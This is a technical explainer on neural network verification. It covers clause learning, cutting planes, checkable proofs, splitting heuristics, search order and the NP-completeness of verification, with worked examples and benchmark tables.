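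NeuralSAT also restarts after 300 branches or 50 seconds and then splits in a different order, which can make even a long clause useful. If the search on the three-neuron network restarts with h1 active and h2 inactive, the clause (a3 ∨ ¬a1 ∨ a2) immediately forces h3 to be active, so the solver skips the half of that branch where h3 is inactive.

Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 hard robustness queries for networks that classify small colour photographs. They had removed queries that α,β-CROWN and another verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. With a 30-minute limit, NeuralSAT solved 58 queries with restarts and 38 without. With restarts, the median number of decisions fell by 9%.

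Both versions learn clauses, so the experiment measures the benefit of restarts rather than of clause learning. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without stored clauses would only try another random order, but they did not test that version. α,β-CROWN, which did not learn clauses at the time, solved all 60 queries. On the small aircraft and digit networks, Marabou's 2021 version and the verifier nnenum, neither of which learns clauses, each proved slightly more properties than NeuralSAT.

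The largest network Duong and colleagues tested had 62,464 neurons, and its learned clauses had 16 literals on average. They calculate that a clause of that length can rule out 2^62,448 activation patterns. But most of those patterns fit no input, so the number is a poor guide to how much work the clauses saved.

### Turning failed branches into linear cuts

A clause has no effect until all but one of its literals are false. The BICCOS method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* instead turns a failed branch into a linear inequality, or cut, which can tighten the relaxation earlier. In the mixed-integer encoding, the variable δ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The cut requires the sum of δ over the neurons that were active in the failed branch, minus the sum over those that were inactive, to be at most the number of active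 ones minus 1.

In the running example, the branch "both active" gives the cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1. The corresponding clause, (¬a1 ∨ ¬a2), forces nothing at the root. But the relaxation already contains h1 ≤ 2·δ1 and h2 ≤ 2·δ2, so adding the cut gives y ≤ 2·(δ1 + δ2) ≤ 2. If the verifier started a new search with this cut, it could close the root without deciding any phase.

The cut does nothing in the tree that produced it, because every remaining branch has δ1 = 0 or δ2 = 0, so δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 already holds. The paper notes that this is true of cuts from failed branches in general, and BICCOS addresses it by removing neurons from the cut. Suppose the three-neuron search finds that "h3 inactive, h1 active, h2 active" fails. The direct cut is δ1 + δ2 − δ3 ≤ 1, which has no effect when h3 is active, since δ3 = 1. Without h3, the cut becomes δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1, and the verifier can close the whole "h3 active"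 branch at once.

To shorten a cut, BICCOS keeps every neuron whose constraint has a positive multiplier in the bound calculation and drops some of the others, starting with those whose splits improved the bound least along the path. It then computes the bound again with the smaller set of phases. If the branch still fails, BICCOS adds the shorter cut and tries to drop more neurons. It also merges pairs of cuts, much as resolution merges two clauses. For example, it combines δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 and δ1 − δ2 ≤ 0 to get δ1 ≤ 0.

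BICCOS also searches the tree level by level, because branches near the root contain few decisions and so give cuts with few terms. Before the main search, it can grow several small trees with different splits and share cuts among them. Like a restart, this helps because a cut that is useless in its own tree may be useful in another.

The paper's ablation measures the share of queries proven. The "generic cuts" come from an integer-programming solver. The automatic setting adds those cuts and the extra trees where it predicts they will help.

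| Benchmark | No cuts | Generic cuts | Failed-branch cuts | With extra trees | Automatic | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 71.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR10, larger network | 47.5% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| oval22 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 70.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| cifar100 | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 62.5% | 84.0% |
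| tinyimagenet | 67.5% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 78.5% |

Learning from failed branches raised the share of queries proved in every row, by 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points. With it, the solver proved every query on the MNIST network that was not already known to fail. The integer-programming solver was too slow to produce useful cuts for the cifar100 and tinyimagenet networks, which are among the largest in the comparison. Cuts from failed branches still added proofs there, but only six for cifar100 and five for tinyimagenet, out of 200 queries each. On oval22, generic cuts helped more than failed-branch cuts, and growing extra trees lowered the number of proofs, probably because they took time away from the main search.

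### Keeping clauses for the next query

Verifiers often receive a series of similar queries about one network, as in Ehlers's search for the largest ε at which an answer stays the same. Most verifiers discard everything they learned from one query before starting the next. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the learned clauses for later queries. Their condition for soundness is that both queries concern the same network and that the new query's allowed inputs and forbidden outputs lie within those of the old one.

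Suppose a counterexample to the new query had the combination of phases that a stored clause forbids. It would also be a counterexample to the old query with the same phases, and the verifier has already shown that no such counterexample exists.

In the running example, the clause (a2) comes from asking whether y can reach 2.5. It still holds if y has to reach 2.7, or if the input square shrinks. It doesn't hold if y only has to reach 1.5, because the input (1, 1) gives y = 2 with h2 inactive. In a search for the largest ε, the verifier can therefore reuse clauses from larger values of ε but not from smaller ones.

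Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and used CaDiCaL to check each node against the stored clauses. They tested three tasks:

- **Largest robust ε.** On 1,000 MNIST images, the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images settled within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
- **Splitting the input range.** When a query timed out, the verifier cut the input region in half and passed its clauses on to both halves. For 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds.
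- **Explaining a classification.** The verifier looked for a small set of pixels that is enough to fix a traffic sign's class. Reuse reduced the average set from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

The stored clauses negate every decision in the failed branch, but they still help because a new query usually leads to a different tree. In the docking task, the verifier recorded an average of 7.9 clauses per attempt, which closed a branch or forced a phase only 1.7 times. Doing either near the root can remove a large subtree, which may explain how so few of these steps nearly halved the time.

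Reuse can't help with queries that the verifier settles without splitting, and Elsaleh and colleagues excluded 189 such queries from the docking test. In the traffic-sign task, only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable conflicts. Even on those 70, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead for the first 20 seconds, because recording clauses takes time.

### Reading clauses from a certificate

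Elastic filtering and BICCOS both have to repeat a check to find out which phases mattered. PICID, the verifier that joins CaDiCaL to Marabou, instead uses a certificate that the LP solver can produce when it finds that a branch is empty. By Farkas's lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some of them can be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added up to give a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −0.5. The multipliers are the certificate, and checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

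PICID writes the linear part of a query as expressions that must equal 0, plus a lower and an upper bound for each variable. A certificate combines the expressions into a single sum. Any solution must make this sum 0, so if the bounds keep it below 0, there is no solution.

In the branch "h1 active, h2 inactive", one equation is enough:

h1 + h2 − y = 0

h1 is at most 2, h2 is at most 0, and y is at least 2.5. So the left side is at most 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 and can't be 0.

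PICID then looks up where each limit came from. The limit on y is part of the query. The limit on h1 follows from the input ranges and held before any decision. Only the limit on h2 comes from a decision, so the clause is (a2).

The same branch also has a certificate that leads to a longer clause. PICID gives each neuron an extra variable d = h − z, which is never negative and has an upper limit of 0 when the neuron is active. By combining more equations, the LP solver could obtain

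x1 + x2 + d1 + h2 − y = 0

The left side is at most 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5, so this is also a valid certificate. But it uses the limit on d1, which comes from the decision to make h1 active, and the resulting clause is (¬a1 ∨ a2). The clause's length therefore depends on which certificate the LP solver returns.

A limit can also come from a lemma, a bound that Marabou derived from a ReLU during the search. For example, if h1 is at most 5, then so is z1. Each lemma has its own certificate, so PICID traces its limits in the same way until only the query and the decisions are left. It numbers the lemmas in order and lets each depend only on earlier ones, so the trace always ends. Before following the lemmas, it discards any that the certificate doesn't need. The same procedure gives CaDiCaL the reasons for phases that Marabou has forced, so CaDiCaL can use them in its conflict analysis.

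### What PICID gained over Marabou

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format but has no SAT solver. They used four sets of queries from VNN-COMP: aircraft networks (acasxu, 300 neurons each), neural controllers (cersyve, 64 to 198), text classifiers (safenlp, 128) and digit classifiers (mnist_fc, 512 or 1,024). The time limit per query was 90 minutes for acasxu and mnist_fc, and 30 minutes for the others. Each cell below gives the number of properties reported as proven, then the number of counterexamples.

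| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou | PICID | PICID on 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 180 | 82 / 40 | 95 / 42 | 110 / 45 |
| cersyve | 20 | 7 / 10 | 8 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| safenlp | 1,080 | 202 / 578 | 246 / 620 | 263 / 632 |
| mnist_fc | 540 | 165 / 36 | 209 / 25 | 215 / 54 |

On unsatisfiable queries that every version solved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou without using more cores. On satisfiable queries, it ranged from 2.9 times as fast on average to taking about 1.5 times as long. On the digit networks, PICID found 11 fewer counterexamples. Solving an unsatisfiable query requires ruling patterns out, which clauses do, but the solver can finish a satisfiable query as soon as it happens to try the right branch. PICID also chooses its splits differently from Marabou, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from clause learning.

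NeuralSAT did better than either on acasxu, where it settled all 180 queries and took 76 seconds on average for those it proved. It uses fast bounds that PICID leaves out because they are hard to turn into detailed proofs.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a satisfiable answer by running the counterexample through the network. With most verifiers, users have to trust an unsatisfiable answer, even though these are large programs that round their numbers and may contain bugs. Certificates let a verifier write down a proof. In its simplest form, the proof is a copy of the search tree with a certificate at each leaf. A checker confirms that every split covers both phases and that every certificate adds up to a contradiction.

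When a SAT solver directs the search, resolution steps take the place of the tree. For the running example, the whole proof fits in four lines:

| Step | Sum that must equal 0 | Its largest possible value | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1 + h2 − y | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | (a1) |
| 2 | h1 + h2 − y | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 | (a2) |
| 3 | 2·x1 + d1 + d2 − y | 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 | (¬a1 ∨ ¬a2) |
| 4 | none, resolution of steps 1 to 3 | – | empty clause |

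The empty clause has no literals and can never be true, so the query has no solution. The checker doesn't need a record of how the solver found these steps or in what order it searched.

PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An Alethe proof lists the query's constraints as assumptions, followed by steps that each give a rule, the earlier lines it uses and the clause it derives. Marabou's certificates contain multipliers only for the equations, while Alethe also requires one for every limit, so PICID calculates the missing ones with exact arithmetic. If rounding errors spoiled a certificate, PICID marks the corresponding step as a hole, a claim without a proof.

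An independent program, Carcara, then checks the file. It also uses exact arithmetic and has far less code than PICID, though nobody has formally verified Carcara. Other tools can translate Alethe proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small trusted core.

In the runs without parallel search, PICID returned "unsatisfiable" for 558 queries. It settled 54 of these during preprocessing and wrote no proof for them. The other 504 proofs fared as follows:

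| Benchmark | Proofs | Passed | With holes | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 |
| cersyve | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| safenlp | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| mnist_fc | 201 | 201 | 0 | 0 |

More than 99% of the proofs passed. The failures were concentrated in one benchmark, where three of eight proofs had holes or were invalid. With 16 cores, 527 of 544 proofs passed, three had holes, two were invalid, and Carcara ran out of time or memory on the other twelve.

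On one cersyve query, PICID returned "unsatisfiable" although Marabou had found a counterexample. The proof had holes, which marked the branches where the error could have occurred. Running Carcara as well would have alerted a user to the possible error and given them a short list of branches to examine.

Checking a proof can take as long as verification. For acasxu, PICID took 631 seconds on average to prove a property, and Carcara took 503 seconds to check the proof. With 16 cores, PICID proved more properties, but the average checking time rose to 1,014 seconds. Isac and colleagues suspect that checking took longer because the parallel searches don't share clauses and so prove similar facts several times.

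NeuralSAT also produces proofs, but they contain less detail, so its checker has to re-solve mixed-integer programs using rounded arithmetic. Of its 135 unsatisfiable answers on acasxu, 58 had proofs that passed the check, 22 had proofs whose checks ran out of time or memory, and 55 had no proof. The average check took 2,816 seconds. NeuralSAT solved more queries than PICID, but fewer of its answers came with a checked proof.

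### Making the proofs smaller

Marabou records every lemma it derives, in case a later step needs it, and many turn out to be unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace the lemmas back from each failed leaf and delete those that no certificate uses. They then look for lemmas that a certificate uses but doesn't need. For example, if a certificate shows that a sum is at most −0.5, and a lemma lowered that limit by only 0.3, the limit without the lemma would be −0.2, which is still enough for a contradiction.

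On average, the best version of the procedure made proofs 37% to 82% smaller, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. PICID extracts its clauses with a variant of this procedure, so the analysis that shortens the proof also strengthens the clauses.

### What the proofs leave out

PICID's proofs don't cover preprocessing, in which Marabou translates the network and the property into equations and simplifies them. If Marabou makes a mistake at this stage, Carcara checks a correct proof of the wrong statement. PICID settled 54 queries during preprocessing, nearly a tenth of its unsatisfiable answers, and these have no proof.

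The proofs also assume ideal arithmetic, because the query describes a network that computes without rounding. Carcara's exact calculations therefore catch the verifier's rounding errors, but not the deployed network's. If the property holds only by a very small margin, the deployed network may violate it even though every step of the proof is correct.

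## Which neuron to split, and in what order to search

When a branch stays open, a verifier chooses what to split, which largely determines the size of the tree. It also chooses which open branch to check next, which determines how soon it finds a counterexample.

The visiting order can't shorten a proof on its own, because a proof has to close every leaf. In the running example, where y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) and the query is whether y can reach 2.5, the verifier checks all five nodes of the tree whether it starts with "h1 active" or "h1 inactive". The order doesn't change the number of nodes checked in any tree where each split depends only on the phases already set in that branch. Learned clauses are the exception, since a clause learned in one branch can close or shrink others.

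For a satisfiable query, the search order can greatly affect how many nodes the verifier checks. Suppose a tree splits 20 neurons on every path and only one leaf contains a counterexample. A verifier that goes straight to this leaf checks 21 nodes, while one that reaches it last checks all 2,097,151.

### Neurons or input ranges

Instead of fixing a neuron's phase, a verifier can cut the range of an input in half and compute new bounds for each half. Here is the running example with splits on x1, showing the triangle LP's maximum for y:

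```
x1 in [−1, 1]             3      open
├── x1 in [−1, 0]         1.33   closed
└── x1 in [0, 1]          2.67   open
    ├── x1 in [0, 0.5]    1.8    closed
    └── x1 in [0.5, 1]    2.4    closed
```

This tree also has five nodes. Splitting x2 first would take seven nodes, because both halves then have a maximum of 2.67 and need another split.

An input split narrows the range of every neuron that depends on that input, which makes it effective when there are few inputs. The aircraft networks have five inputs and 300 neurons, and halving every input once gives only 32 boxes. This helps explain why input splitting did so well on them in the earlier comparison by Bunel and his co-authors. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs, so halving each once would give 2^784 boxes, and halving one pixel's range barely changes the bounds. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound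 for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, report that input-splitting rules work well on small problems but become too slow with many inputs or choose poorly on convolutional networks. A single neuron combines many pixels, so fixing its phase can affect the bounds much more than splitting one pixel.

Phase splitting is also guaranteed to finish, because the linear program becomes exact once every phase is set, whereas input splitting may never finish. If the query were whether y can exceed 2, the phase tree would settle it with the same five nodes. With input splits, the box at the corner (1, 1) always contains points on both sides of x1 = x2, where h2 changes phase, so the relaxation allows a y slightly above 2 however small the box becomes.

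### Scoring the neurons

SAT solvers usually choose the variable with the highest activity score. MiniSat raises a variable's score whenever the variable takes part in a conflict and lets old scores decay, so the search concentrates on the causes of recent failures. The scores take very little time to update, but they contain no information at the start and don't use the network's weights.

Marabou has a numerical counterpart called pseudo-impact, which Swisa and Katz (2025) describe in *Learning to Split*. Marabou measures how far the current solution is from satisfying all the ReLUs, and keeps a running average for each neuron of how much this error changed after splits on it. It next splits the neuron with the highest average.

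Polarity needs no history. For a neuron whose z lies between l and u, it is

(l + u)/(u − l)

The rule picks the neuron whose value is closest to 0. A neuron with range [−2, 2] has a value of 0, while one with range [−0.5, 2] has a value of 0.6. Splitting the second neuron would leave one branch with most of the original range, so that branch's bounds would hardly improve.

However, a neuron's polarity doesn't depend on whether the neuron affects the property. In the three-neuron version of the example, h3 = ReLU(x3) has no influence on y, but its range of [−1, 1] gives it the same polarity as h1 and h2. The tree grows from 5 nodes to 11 if the solver splits h3 first and doesn't shorten its clauses.

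BaBSR, the rule that Bunel, Lu and colleagues introduced, estimates how much each split would improve the output bound. The top edge of a neuron's triangle is −ul/(u − l) above the true output at z = 0. This gap times the neuron's weight in the bound is the amount that relaxing the neuron adds to the bound. In the example, h1 and h2 each add 1, which accounts for the 2 in the bound y ≤ x1 + 2. The third neuron adds 0, so BaBSR splits it last. The full score also includes a term for the constant in the neuron's z. One backward pass through the network gives every neuron's score.

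BaBSR doesn't calculate how a split would change the bounds of other neurons. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), which α,β-CROWN uses, corrects for this. It shortlists neurons by their BaBSR scores, tries both phases of each one, and computes the resulting bounds before choosing which one to split.

### Looking further ahead

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, treat FSB as a one-level case of lookahead, a technique from SAT solving, and extend it to two levels. In Marabou, their procedure works like this:

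1. It selects ten candidate neurons with a quick score similar to polarity.
2. For each candidate, it tries both phases and updates the bounds. In each of the two cases it then splits a second neuron, which BaBSR or pseudo-impact picks.
3. It counts how many other neurons have become stable in each of the four resulting cases.
4. It combines the counts, undoes the trial splits and splits the candidate with the best score.

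If the two sides of a split have scores a and b, the combined score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilises nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8, while one that stabilises five on each side scores about 2.3. The formula favours balanced splits because a lopsided split leaves one branch almost as hard as before.

Each candidate requires six bound computations, two at the first level and four at the second, so choosing one split takes about 60 computations. Davis and colleagues therefore use lookahead only for the top five levels of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most branches. The table shows how many queries Marabou settled with a limit of 30 minutes per query. NAP is a set of queries about activation patterns, and the MNIST rows give the number of layers and the neurons per layer.

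| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | With lookahead | Pseudo-impact | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| nn4sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20 × 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 × 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 × 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The study's "up to 57% more solved instances" comes from the first row, where BaBSR went from 30 solved instances to 47. Across all six benchmarks, lookahead increased the number of settled queries by 3% with BaBSR and 2% with pseudo-impact. It slows down easy queries but helps with some hard ones. One NAP query went from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, with almost all of the longer time spent on lookahead, while one nn4sys query fell from 538 seconds to 66.

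α,β-CROWN settled 619 of the 1,072 queries with lookahead and 617 without it. On unsatisfiable queries that needed splitting, lookahead cut the average time by 8% to 22%, depending on the network, although Davis and colleagues report average speedups of 15% to 24%. The smaller benefit is unsurprising, because α,β-CROWN already looked one level ahead with FSB.

Trial splits can also produce facts that hold for every input. For example, the later neuron with z3 = y − 2.5 looks unstable at the root, but if the verifier tries all four combinations of h1 and h2, it finds that y is at most 2 in each. The four cases cover every input, so the verifier can fix the neuron as inactive. Davis and colleagues used this technique in Marabou, where it didn't change the number of NAP queries settled but cut the average nn4sys time from 148 to 115 seconds.

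In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) use trial splits only to collect such facts and leave the choice of split to other rules. Before the search, their program tries both phases of every unstable neuron with a quick bound computation. If one phase fails, the other must hold everywhere. If one phase forces a second neuron's phase, the program stores this as a two-literal clause. In the running example, "h1 inactive" and "h2 inactive" both fail, so the program learns (a1) and (a2) before making any decision. With both neurons active, y is at most 2 and the query is unsatisfiable.

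A SAT solver then compares each branch with the stored clauses and can close it without computing any bounds. The stored clauses also help shorten clauses the verifier learns later. If a learned clause forbids three phases together, and the first phase forces the second, the verifier can drop the second from the clause. The program repeats the trials when the search returns to the root and has fixed new phases since the last round. Davis and Wu report proving up to 34% more properties in tests with Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

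### Learning a rule from earlier queries

Swisa and Katz trained a neural network to choose the splits in Marabou. The network receives the bounds and scores of each neuron, the depth of the branch and the number of splits so far, and it picks a neuron and the phase to try first. They first trained it to imitate the existing rules, then used reinforcement learning, in which the network makes its own choices and receives a reward or penalty for each.

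The penalty for a split depends on the size of the subtree below it. With k undecided neurons, a full subtree contains 2^k − 1 splits. If k is 10 and the verifier closes the subtree after 31 splits, the penalty is 31/1,023, or about 0.03. A split that leads to the full subtree gets a penalty of 1. Swisa and Katz first tried a fixed penalty per step, but it didn't guide the search well enough. Learning without imitation didn't help either.

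They trained one network on safety properties of the aircraft networks and another on local robustness, using about 5% of the queries and two hours for each. The table covers the remaining queries. Each query had a one-hour limit, and those left unsettled are counted as taking the full hour. All four methods used pseudo-impact for the first three splits.

| Rule | Safety, settled of 170 | Mean time | Robustness, settled of 2,970 | Mean time |
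|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The learned rule came first in every column, but it took only 10% less time than polarity, a one-line formula, on safety queries and 6% less on robustness queries. It also needed about 5% more iterations of Marabou's main loop than polarity in both tests, so it did not save time by taking fewer steps. The experiment covers only one family of small networks, and the robustness queries all concern a single network. NeuralSAT, which computes bounds faster, settled all 180 aircraft queries in the comparison with PICID, which suggests that better bounds would help Marabou more here than a better splitting rule.

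### Choosing the next branch

Depth-first search follows one branch until it closes, then returns to the nearest open one. SAT solvers search roughly this way, which takes little memory because the solver stores only the current path. Breadth-first search checks every branch at one level before going deeper. Best-first search scores all open branches and explores the highest-scoring one next, so it has to keep all of them in memory.

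Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, score a branch by how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min

Here p is the lowest margin by which the property holds under the relaxation, so a negative p means the relaxation allows a violation. Dividing by p_min, the most negative margin, scales this term between 0 and 1. K is the number of neurons in the network, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A branch with a positive p is closed and scores −∞. If the relaxation's violating input also breaks the property in the real network, the score is +∞ and the search ends.

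A more negative p suggests a more serious violation. Depth counts because each split removes one neuron's relaxation, so a violation deep in the tree is less likely to be spurious. In the paper's example, the root has p = −2.7 and its two children have −2.65 and −2.52. The children have the same depth, so the first scores higher because its p is more negative. The verifier splits it and finds a counterexample after five checks, compared with seven for breadth-first search.

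The score is only a guess, so always taking the highest could trap the search in the wrong part of the tree. The program ABONN, which Fukuda and colleagues wrote, therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became known through game-playing programs. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the child with the larger value of

R + c · √(2 · ln N / n)

until it reaches a branch that it hasn't split yet. R is the highest score found below that child, n is the number of nodes in the child's subtree, and N is the number in the parent's. The second term gives a bonus to parts of the tree that the search has neglected. Suppose one child has R = 0.6 and 15 nodes and the other has R = 0.5 and 3 nodes, so that N is 19. With c = 0.2, the default, the values are about 0.73 and 0.78, and the search moves to the second child. With c = 0, it would always follow the higher score. After each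 split, the program updates R for every node on the path back to the root.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a program that uses the same score in two other ways. Its greedy version always follows the higher score, which makes it a best-first search. The other version imitates simulated annealing, in which a "temperature" controls how often the search chooses at random. When two children score 0.6 and 0.5, this version takes the lower-scoring one about 45% of the time at the start and about 6% after 300 rounds.

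Both studies used local robustness queries with a 1,000-second limit, but the sets of queries differed. The table shows how many queries each program settled.

| Program and images | Queries | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN, MNIST | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
| ABONN, CIFAR10 | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |
| Oliva, MNIST | 178 | 161 | 131 | 162 greedy, 152 annealing |
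| Oliva, CIFAR10 | 512 | 115 | 176 | 377 greedy, 358 annealing |

On CIFAR10, guided search settled more than three times as many queries as breadth-first search with the same bounds and splitting rule. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative because α,β-CROWN depends on a GPU for much of its speed, and both teams used a machine with eight processor cores and mention no GPU.

The gain came mainly from violated properties. On those, Oliva's greedy version had a median speedup over breadth-first search of about 2.5 times on one CIFAR10 network and 3 times on another. On proven properties, Zhang and colleagues found little difference, as expected, because a proof has to cover every leaf. The greedy version could also be much slower than the baseline, taking about 50 times as long on one MNIST query.

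ABONN also made no difference to the speed of proving properties on the smaller MNIST network. But on the deepest CIFAR10 network, it was faster for both proven and violated properties. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that the search order led to better choices of neurons to split. However, their published algorithm picks each neuron based on the phases already set in the branch, which would give the same tree in any order, so the result still lacks a clear explanation.

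Much of the speedup may come from going deeper into the tree sooner. Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 on 25 queries, and the average speedup over breadth-first search stayed between 3.4 and 4.7, peaking at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1 the score depends only on depth, so the search is close to depth-first, and it was still at least 3.4 times as fast on average. Neither study includes an ordinary depth-first search for comparison.

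### Searching a grid of inputs

Another type of search tries individual inputs instead of ruling out whole regions. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues choose a region around an image and a set of small changes with fixed step sizes. They search every combination of these changes within the region, which is possible because there are finitely many. The search goes layer by layer, so in deeper layers the steps change the neurons' values instead of the pixels. If a misclassification exists among the combinations covered, the search will find one.

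This guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the points between the steps. In the running example, suppose x1 and x2 can each be −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 or 0.8. The largest y among these 25 points is 1.6, so the search would miss that y can reach 1.8. Because it can miss such values, the method can prove that a property is false but not that it is true, so Bunel, Lu and colleagues class it as unsound.

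A limit on how fast the output can change would also cover the points between grid points. In this network, changing each input by up to 0.2 changes y by at most 0.4. Every point of the square is within 0.2 of a grid point in each coordinate, so y is at most 1.6 + 0.4 = 2 everywhere. Checking the 25 points is then enough to prove that y can't reach 2.5. With many inputs, however, the grid becomes far too large to check. Five values for each of 784 pixels would give 5^784 images.

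*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) treats changes to an input as moves in a game and explores them with Monte Carlo tree search. The program stores the best input found so far, which converges to the best possible one once the program has explored the whole tree. If it stops earlier, it gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest counterexample.

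### Splitting the tree across processors

Different processors can search different branches at the same time. With 16 processors, a verifier can split four neurons and give each processor one of the 16 branches. The time saved depends on how evenly the splits divide the work. If 15 branches take a minute each and the last takes an hour, the search takes an hour, compared with 75 minutes on one processor. Verifiers can reduce this imbalance by splitting any branch that exceeds a time limit and sharing the parts among processors.

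Rules that favour balanced splits are useful for parallel verification. One such rule, the polarity rule, comes from a 2020 paper on parallel verification by Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues. SAT solvers can use a method called cube-and-conquer for the same purpose. A lookahead solver makes the first splits, and CDCL solvers then work on the resulting branches in parallel.

Using 16 processors can make a proof at most 16 times faster. If each additional unstable neuron doubles the size of the tree, that speedup allows only four more neurons in the same time. A satisfiable query can gain more, because one processor may start in a branch that contains a solution and that a single-processor search would have reached last.

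Processors that don't share learned clauses may also repeat one another's work, as PICID's parallel searches probably do. When a GPU bounds a batch of branches at once, the visiting order matters only if more branches are open than fit in one batch.

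## Why the search tree grows exponentially

Each additional unstable neuron can double the search tree. Tighter bounds, learned clauses and good splitting rules make this happen less often, but none of them prevents it on every network. Any SAT problem can be rewritten as a query about a small ReLU network, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

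### Writing a formula as a network

3-SAT is the SAT problem restricted to clauses with at most three literals. Take the clause (x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3), and let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single neuron can evaluate it:

1 − ReLU(1 − (x1 + (1 − x2) + x3))

The sum x1 + (1 − x2) + x3 counts the true literals. If at least one literal is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and the whole expression equals 1. If none is true, the ReLU outputs 1 and the expression equals 0. An output y1 sums these values over all c clauses, so true-or-false inputs satisfy the formula exactly when y1 = c.

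However, a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. With every input at 1/2, any clause with two or more literals has a sum of at least 1, so y1 equals c even if the formula has no solution. A second output, y2, rules out such inputs by adding up the following term for each variable:

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This term equals x for x ≤ 1/2 and 1 − x for x ≥ 1/2, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The query is whether some input with every x between 0 and 1 gives y1 ≥ c and y2 ≤ 0. The query is satisfiable exactly when the formula has a solution.

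The four-clause formula from the first section, with variables q, r and s, has one solution: q = 1, r = 0 and s = 0. For this input the network gives y1 = 4 and y2 = 0. Removing q leaves the clauses (r ∨ s), (r ∨ ¬s), (¬r ∨ s) and (¬r ∨ ¬s), which have no solution. Each of the four true-or-false inputs then violates one clause and gives y1 = 3. The input r = s = 1/2 gives y1 = 4, but it also gives y2 = 1, so the query is unsatisfiable.

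The network has one hidden layer with one neuron per clause and two per variable, one of which carries x itself to the output. A program can construct the network in about the time it takes to read the formula. Since 3-SAT is NP-hard, verification is NP-hard too, even for networks with one hidden layer.

### What the hardness result implies

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. When the question is whether a counterexample exists, the phases of the unstable neurons can serve as the certificate. They take one bit each, and once they are fixed, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a counterexample with those phases exists. One can also check a counterexample by running it through the network, as Isac and colleagues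 point out, but its coordinates are real numbers, and writing them down might take too many digits.

Verification is therefore both in NP and NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete. Katz and colleagues published the first proof of this in the paper that introduced Reluplex. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later corrected the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for very simple networks.

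If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, every complete verifier takes longer than polynomial time on some queries. A stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, states that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. It implies the same for every complete verifier, but P ≠ NP alone does not.

No known method gives every unsatisfiable query a short certificate. If NP differs from coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has such a certificate, then some true properties of networks have no short proof of any kind. Even a verifier that always chose the best neuron to split would need a very large tree to prove those properties.

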